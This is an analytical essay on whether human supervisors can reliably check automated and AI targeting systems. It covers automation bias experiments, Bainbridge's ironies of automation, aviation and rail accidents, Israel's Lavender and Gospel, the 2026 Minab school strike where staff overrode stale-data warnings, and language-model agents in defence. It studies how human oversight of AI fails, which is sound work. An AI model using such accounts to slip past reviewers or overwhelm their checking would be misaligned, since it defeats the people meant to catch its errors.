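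The US directive on autonomy in weapons says that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. This default is close to a safe state for a drone hunting tanks, since the usual result is a missed target. An uncrewed boat that protects a crewed ship from missiles has no similarly safe default, because people on the ship may die if the boat holds its fire.

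## What a human supervisor can be relied on to do

Where a machine has no safe state, designers often rely on a person to step in, and commanders cite that person's role as a reassurance. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The protection this offers depends on whether the person can notice a wrong recommendation and stop it from being carried out.

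### Approving, watching and taking over

A human supervisor may have to approve each action (in the loop), watch the machine and stop it if necessary (on the loop), or take over its job after it has failed. These jobs place different demands on the supervisor.

| What the person needs | Approving | Watching | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine each case | Enough to notice an error and stop it before it does harm | Enough to work out what is happening and regain control |
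| Independent information | Evidence beyond the machine's own conclusion | A view that stays correct when the machine is wrong | Working instruments, and a picture of the whole situation |
| Skill | Judging a case without help | Knowing what normal looks like, and staying alert | Recent practice at the task, including in emergencies |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse without penalty | Freedom to stop the machine on suspicion | Control that the machine does not contest |

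Accidents often involve a person who had most of what they needed to intervene, but not all of it. The signallers on the Cambrian line had time and could have stopped the trains, but their screen depended on the software that had failed. The Lion Air captain knew how to fly, but MCAS kept moving the tail against his inputs. Israeli officers may have lacked time to check targets in Gaza. They reportedly spent only seconds on each, though this has since been disputed.

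An approver also sees only what the software displays. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who gives too much weight to the recommended target from one whose software has already filtered out the alternatives. More care would help the first commander but not the second.

### Automation bias, justified trust and inattention

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

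Relying on a machine is not a bias if the machine deserves it. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, a machine does so with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

When the person and the machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right whenever its accuracy, p, is higher than the person's, a. If the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, the machine is right in about 83% of their disagreements. A person who always defers to the machine will be wrong in the other 17%, but those errors alone do not show bias. Bias means relying on the machine more than its record, or the evidence on the screen, warrants.

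People can be inattentive without trusting anything too much, as when a guard dozes off and misses an intruder. In practice, inattention and excessive trust are hard to separate, because people stop looking when they believe a machine will detect problems for them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to notice. Those with an aid that was usually right caught only 59% of the events the aid missed, although their instruments showed those events.

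### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why supervisors fail comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, who wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, including rescue when the automation fails.
2. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault.
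3. Nobody can keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour.
4. A failure usually comes with unusual conditions, so the rescuer needs more skill than normal operation requires.
5. The more reliable the automation, the less practised and attentive the person who must rescue it.

Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no such preparation. Bainbridge also points out that making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

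Bainbridge's argument is about how well people rescue failed automation, not the total number of accidents. If automation fails in an operation with probability f and a person rescues a failure with probability r, the chance of an accident is f(1 − r). Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 operations and people rescue 99% of the failures, which gives one accident in 100,000 operations. Engineers then make failures ten times rarer. Accidents halve if the rescue rate falls to 95%, but double if it falls to 80%. Whether accidents fall therefore depends on how fast people's ability to rescue declines as failures become rarer, which she did not measure.

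In 2014, NASA researchers led by Stephen Casner tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about diagnosis better than her worry about manual flying.

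### Evidence from cockpits and cabs

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not recover the aircraft from the stall. All 228 people aboard died less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

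The French accident investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The warnings made the problem harder to diagnose. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the stall warning, which could then sound again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The crash is strong evidence that a licensed, rested pilot may fail when suddenly required to take over from the automation, but it does not show how often this happens. Other Airbus crews had encountered similar icing while cruising and kept control.

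Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The group concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and has nobody to catch a mistake. The resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking. Better equipment could change the finding, but the proposer has to prove that the arrangement is as safe. Military targeting has no comparable rule requiring a force to prove that one supervisor is as safe as two.

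On London's Central line, automatic equipment drives the trains between stations, while an operator in the cab works the doors and starts the train. At Notting Hill Gate on 31 January 2018, the doors closed on a passenger's bag, and the door system did not detect it. The operator had a camera view of the platform but did not notice that she was trapped. The train dragged her about 75 metres along the platform and then into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. This accident alone cannot show that automatic driving had dulled the operator's attention, because drivers of manually driven trains have also missed trapped passengers.

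Naomi Dunn and Ann Williamson reported in 2012 that people driving a monotonous route in a train simulator did much worse over time when the task required little mental effort. A small increase in mental demand largely prevented the decline. The participants drove by hand, so the result applies only indirectly to automatic operation, which leaves even less work for the person, but it suggests that a supervisor needs something real to do.

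### The Vincennes

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's combat system had the right data, but the crew misread it and took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

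The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew members to distort what they read.

Aegis displayed correct height and speed data but left the identification to people, and nobody seems to have knowingly overruled the system. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as harm from algorithm aversion, but they overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

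The display also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so a crew member had to compare successive height readings on a small one. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Later analysts argued that someone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height. A display that showed the airliner was climbing might have saved it, as might a more automated system.

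### Experiments with advice on targets

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian and shown for 0.65 seconds. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

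| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those with a plain machine with a text box. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. Giving way would often have been sensible if the robot had been more able, but their mistake was to believe this without evidence. Because nobody told them which answers were right, they could not discover that they were wrong about the robot. Officers who never find out whom a strike killed have the same difficulty.

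Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not model real military targeting. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, whereas an analyst can study a picture that stays on the screen. The experiments are therefore good evidence about people who are unsure and have nothing to check against, but weaker evidence about approvers in general.

In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), participants could check the advice they received against what they had seen. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and were told it came from an algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice, far less often than Holbrook's participants, but in many of these rounds the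 advice matched their first answer.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after an algorithm's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures measure switching, which is a good use of advice when the new answer is correct.

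Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. For the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, they estimated with a statistical model that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

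The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and none of them was tired, frightened or responsible for a real strike. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is poor evidence of aversion to the advice because it appears to include rounds in which the advice only confirmed a correct first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the algorithm advised them in about four-ninths of these, or roughly 524. The published percentage is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of advised rounds.

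The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests that military personnel trust algorithms too little. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), summarising what appears to be the same study, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. Carnegie reports that the study found no automation bias, but urges caution about relying on a single study.

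A preference for human sources does not show that people catch a machine's mistakes. An officer who approved 80% of an algorithm's wrong targets and 90% of a colleague's would count as averse to algorithms while letting most errors through. To find out how often officers catch errors, researchers would have to give them recommendations known to be wrong, at a realistic pace and over a whole shift. The evidence so far does not support the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it also does not establish how often they can generally be expected to refuse.

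### Which remedies have measured effects

Training works best when it includes examples of the machine failing. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. AI tools may more easily mislead people who think well of the technology, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*.

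To prepare operators to take over, Bainbridge recommended regular manual operation or practice on a simulator. Regulators in Europe and the United States have required more training in stall recovery since the Air France crash. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the training's effect on them cleanly.

Delaying a computer's suggestion, or having people decide before they see it, can also reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested three designs with 199 people choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the computer's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the designs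 less. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that inserting pauses when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong AI answers to which users switched.

Supervisors who make a first judgement before seeing a machine's advice can still be misled by it. In the drone and aircraft experiments, all participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. A first judgement helps most when the evidence remains in view and the person has to compare it with the recommendation. A pause without new evidence gives an officer little to think about, and in air defence there may be no time to pause.

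Explaining an AI's answers has had mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the preference for human sources, which is an improvement only if the algorithm deserved more trust than people gave it.

Airports provide the best-known example of deliberate test errors. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. The practice addresses people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved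 detection in the periods of rare targets that followed.

Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The airport method partly avoids the loss of trust by telling people at once which errors were tests. A targeting cell that copied it would also need a programmed barrier to stop approved test targets from reaching a weapon. No published trial has measured the method in live military targeting.

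Most of these results come from students, online volunteers and simplified tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that such participants may not represent the professionals who will use a system.

### When a person in the loop is a safeguard

A supervisor's value as a check can be expressed as a catch rate, c, the share of wrong recommendations that the supervisor stops. If a system produces N recommendations and a share e of them are wrong, N·e·(1 − c) wrong actions go ahead. With 10,000 recommendations and an error rate of 2%, a supervisor who catches 90% of errors lets 20 through and one who catches 10% lets 180 through, although both systems have a human in the loop. The share of correct recommendations that the supervisor rejects also matters, because a supervisor who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

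An army can estimate c by planting known errors in exercises. If officers catch all of 30 independent planted errors, the army can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 10% of errors of that kind. The officers should not know which cases are tests. They should also work at the pace and for the hours that a war would demand, because a result from ten cases on a quiet morning is weak evidence of how well they would catch errors after hundreds of cases on a night shift.

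Supervisors' approval is a safeguard when they have the time, evidence, skill and freedom to refuse, and tests show that they catch most errors. Otherwise, having "a human in the loop" is only a step in the procedure, and its main effect may be to provide someone to blame. Stadelmann and colleagues similarly write that a nominal human presence or a formal veto does not amount to meaningful control.

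Some functions leave a supervisor no time to check what the machine is doing. Bainbridge accepted that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A ship's crew under missile attack may not have time to examine each shot, but they can decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic, which part of the sky it covers and when to turn it off.

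## Advice on targets, and when advice becomes the decision

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually call it decision support and say that an officer decides. Whether they have delegated the decision depends on how well that officer can check the AI's recommendations. To find out, one has to trace a target from its first record to the strike and see where someone could have caught a mistake.

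### From a database entry to a strike

The United States keeps lists of fixed targets for possible wars. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, both press accounts from March 2026, describe most of the process such a target goes through.

1. **Data.** The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current.
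2. **Nomination.** Planners propose the entries that suit the aims of an operation.
3. **Vetting.** Analysts check that the place still matches its entry, using recent satellite images if the entry is old. A no-strike list records schools, hospitals and other protected sites.
4. **Approval.** Lawyers review the nomination and a commander approves it, usually a three-star officer.
5. **Strike.** Reviewers look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and a crew then launches a weapon at the approved coordinates.
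6. **Assessment.** Analysts work out what the weapon hit and whether it was the intended target.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is used mostly before a target is approved. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. The Washington Post reported that before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It can also help to choose munitions, and it uses a language model to summarise documents. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and with Maven much of that work took minutes.

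The commander at step 4 therefore judges a package that other people and software put together. If a wrong entry looks the same as a right one, the commander can reject it only by asking for evidence outside the package.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Armies target individual fighters as well as fixed sites, and a learned model used to find fighters among civilians can produce far more names than people can check. As an invented example, suppose a model screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else.

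| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

The model is right about 949,500 people, so its developers could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Yet only about 15% of the people it flags are fighters. If b is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

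sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

When fighters are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, because a small error rate applies to a very large group.

The reviewers have to find 9,000 fighters among 58,500 names, which is most of the work of identifying them. At 20 seconds per name, this would take 325 hours. At half an hour per name, it would take 29,250 hours, or about a year's work for 15 people. If the reviewers rejected 90% of the civilians and kept every fighter, 4,950 civilians would remain, about 35% of the approved names. To reduce that share to 1%, they would have to reject 99.8% of the civilians.

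The result changes if the army first uses other intelligence to narrow the search. In a group of 100,000 people of whom 30% are fighters, the same model would flag 30,500, and about 89% of them would be fighters. A commander therefore can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing which group was screened. The reviewers also need evidence that the model hasn't already used. If the model flagged a man because he often phones a known fighter, rechecking his phone records adds almost nothing.

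### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about such a system concern Lavender, which Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 early in the war. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct.

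At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong, and reviewing each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. The 90% figure describes the people flagged, so if it is right, Lavender did much better than the invented model above. But it is a weak basis for using the system throughout a war, because a sample of 300 could estimate the rate only to within three or four percentage points, and only for the settings in use that week. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Belonging to an organisation also does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

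The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal definitions. The Guardian also published accounts from the same six officers, so its report is not separate confirmation. No outside body has published an audit. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would show which account is closer to the truth.

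The Gospel, a second Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the army itself has publicised the volume. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. That is a more than 700-fold increase. The army says that a human analyst checks each recommendation. If so, either the number of analysts grew enormously or they spent much less time on each target.

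### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Teachers had begun phoning parents to collect their children after bombs fell on Tehran, and five parents were among the dead, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

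The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The newspaper also reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted that finding.

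Accounts of the attack differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security, an American law journal, describes three hits on the compound, the second on a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils. The Associated Press treats the number of munitions that hit the school as unresolved.

Published death tolls run from 156 to 182. The best documented comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports the same two figures from Minab's prosecutor, along with an official toll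 of 168. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, as cited in Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The figure of 168 is probably the total number of dead, not the number of children. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165.

### How the school stayed on the list

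The DIA's database still coded the building as a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that entry to create the coordinates. At least one analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The no-strike list did not catch the error either. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon office responsible for updating that list, told the Associated Press that people there knew it was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the work.

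In July CNN reported, from three unnamed sources, that the targeting software had displayed warnings. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of that report, users saw a message that an entry rested on data several years old and needed checking again, and a senior officer had to approve the target before it could go on the list. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had hurried to update data on mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, and had left fixed sites largely unverified. US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report.

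Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm, another check, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. In such reviews, staff map where civilians live and work and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts although every top commander he polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. Meanwhile it had developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work, as *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported.

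### Whether people or AI were at fault

The first reports attributed the error to people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources suggested that AI might have prevented it, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have found the school.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times report a different emphasis, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines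 the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it said it had already caught some anomalies.

The two accounts are compatible. The false information about the building was an old database entry, and nobody has reported that a model misread an image of the school. According to the September account, staff failed to correct the entry because some of them thought the software would do it. This would be an error of omission due to automation bias.

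The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting software warned that entries were stale, staff had some reason to expect warnings. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program from the one most staff used, or reached only the senior officers who bypassed them. Neither account makes clear whether the platform with the warnings was part of Maven. Both rely on unnamed officials, who may prefer to share the blame with a contractor, and the contractor has reasons to reject it.

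The investigators' report would settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. Central Command has had the findings since April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it. The public still does not know who approved the target, or whether Maven put the site forward or only carried it over from an older list.

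The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

### Do speed and volume weaken checking?

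Critics of AI targeting argue that it can cause wrongful deaths even if no model makes a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some entries in any large target database are wrong or out of date.
2. Finding them takes an analyst's time, and the number of trained analysts is limited.
3. Software makes it much quicker to propose targets but does not speed up verification by as much.
4. Commanders use the time saved to strike more targets sooner.
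5. Each target therefore gets less checking, and more wrong entries get through.

If a team has 5,000 hours for vetting, it can spend five hours on each target in a list of 1,000, but only one hour on each in a list of 5,000. The fourth premise is about commanders rather than software, because a headquarters that saved a day drawing up its list could choose to spend that day looking at new satellite images.

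The strike at Minab mostly fits this sequence. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, and analysts could not refresh every entry before the bombing began. Two of CNN's sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike. The least certain part of the sequence is whether the software led to the pace. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault and might have done so without Maven, though faster planning made that demand easier to meet.

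Haste also did not create the false entry. The building had been a school for years, and nobody transferred the analyst's remarks to the main database in peacetime. In 1999, long before anyone used AI for targeting, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the seventh week of an air campaign, killing three people. The CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. Bad data can kill people in a slower war too, but in 2026 haste removed several of the remaining chances to find the mistake.

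One case cannot show how large the effect is. To measure it, someone would have to plant stale entries in exercises and count how many the analysts caught as the pace rose.

Software could also strengthen the third step. Bloomberg News reported that several targeting experts want automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check needs no machine learning and might well have found the Minab school. But according to CNN's sources, the system already had an automatic check on the age of its data, and senior officers could override it. Railways also let people override some safeguards, but with compensating limits. A driver who has permission to pass a stop signal must normally go slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. Nobody has reported a comparable restriction, such as a mandatory review of a new image, for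 targets whose warnings a commander had waived.

### When software initiates and people monitor

The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Joint Staff said the revision resulted from a comprehensive process lasting several years. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop applies only to its current systems.

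The change would alter what happens when staff are too busy to check every recommendation. Suppose the software produces 100 recommendations an hour and staff can examine 40. If each one needs approval, the other 60 wait. If the software acts unless somebody objects, those 60 go ahead unexamined, so a shortage of staff lets mistakes through instead of delaying strikes. The phrase "initiates actions" might also cover harmless steps, such as pointing a camera at a suspicious vehicle, so the doctrine does not by itself commit anyone to automatic strikes.

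The revised text also says that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. It adds material on reducing civilian harm. According to Bloomberg News, however, the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them. The doctrine also proposes using AI to check that data from several sources agree. This would help catch an error in one source, but would help less if all of them had copied the same old entry.

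British policy already allows forces to move from approving each action to monitoring. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Supervising a system in real time or setting its limits beforehand can count as such involvement. The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. This plan is mainly for faster connections and does not settle how much checking each target will get.

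### Advice to pilots, controllers and signallers

Civil transport also uses decision support, but the people who receive the advice can usually check it against what is actually happening. Air traffic controllers in Britain use a tool called iFACTS, which predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 18 minutes ahead. A controller can compare its prediction with the radar picture, ask the pilots for their height and course, and watch whether the aircraft converge. Software can also suggest or set routes for a railway signaller. A poor choice of route delays trains, but the interlocking still blocks any combination of routes that would let them collide.

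Feedback in these jobs is quick and frequent. Many times in a shift, a controller learns within minutes whether a predicted conflict was real, whereas a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building.

Some advice in aviation is almost as hard to check as a target package. On 20 March 2009 the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne calculated their take-off settings on a laptop, but a pilot had entered a weight 100 tonnes too low. The program worked correctly and returned speeds and a thrust setting much too low for the aircraft. The tail struck the runway and the aircraft ran off the end before it climbed away, though it later landed safely with 275 people on board. Australian investigators noted that take-off figures vary so much between flights that pilots have little sense of what looks right. As at Minab, several people could have caught the false input but did not. But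 this crew found out within seconds that something was wrong, and the captain applied full thrust.

Collision-avoidance equipment leaves pilots even less room to judge. When two airliners get dangerously close, a programmed system called TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before their closest approach. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian crew to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. They followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS when a controller's instructions conflict with it. Aviation has in effect delegated that decision to TCAS, whose software must meet design assurance level B, the second highest. An officer with 20 seconds to judge a name has about as little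 time as those pilots, but engineers have proposed the lower levels D and E for military target recognisers.

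## General-purpose models and agents in defence

The collision-avoidance system TCAS has one job, and engineers can list the ways it might fail, such as giving no warning, a late or needless one, or the wrong direction. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on a vast collection of text, and often images. Users then give it many different tasks, such as translating an intercepted message, summarising a report, drafting a plan or writing a program.

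Safety analysis in aviation and rail starts from a defined function with defined limits. Engineers identify how the function can fail and how much harm each failure could do, then use the harm to determine how rare the failure must be. With a general-purpose model, the user sets the function in each prompt, and the input can be any text. Omitting a word from a summary of a canteen contract does no harm, but omitting "not" from a summary of who lives in a house could lead to a family being killed. Engineers therefore cannot derive an integrity level from the model alone, because the worst possible harm depends on how it is used. Aviation and rail regulators have not had to solve this problem, because they approve equipment for particular duties, and the learned components they are now considering mostly do one thing each.

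An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the last result. Agents can fail in more ways than a model without tools, because they can take any harmful action their tools allow as well as give wrong answers.

### What the US military uses

The best-documented example is Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to a court order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's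 uses. Bloomberg News reported that the military also used Anthropic's tools in the war with Iran. The Maven targeting system uses a language model to summarise documents.

These accounts describe the work only in broad terms. "Operational planning", for example, could mean drafting a fuel schedule or choosing which bridge to bomb. The accounts also do not include error rates or the number of steps between the model's output and a strike.

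In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. As described, the network is decision support, but an agent that gathers information also selects where to look and what to leave out. If one agent works from another's summary, a mistake can pass through several agents before a person sees the result.

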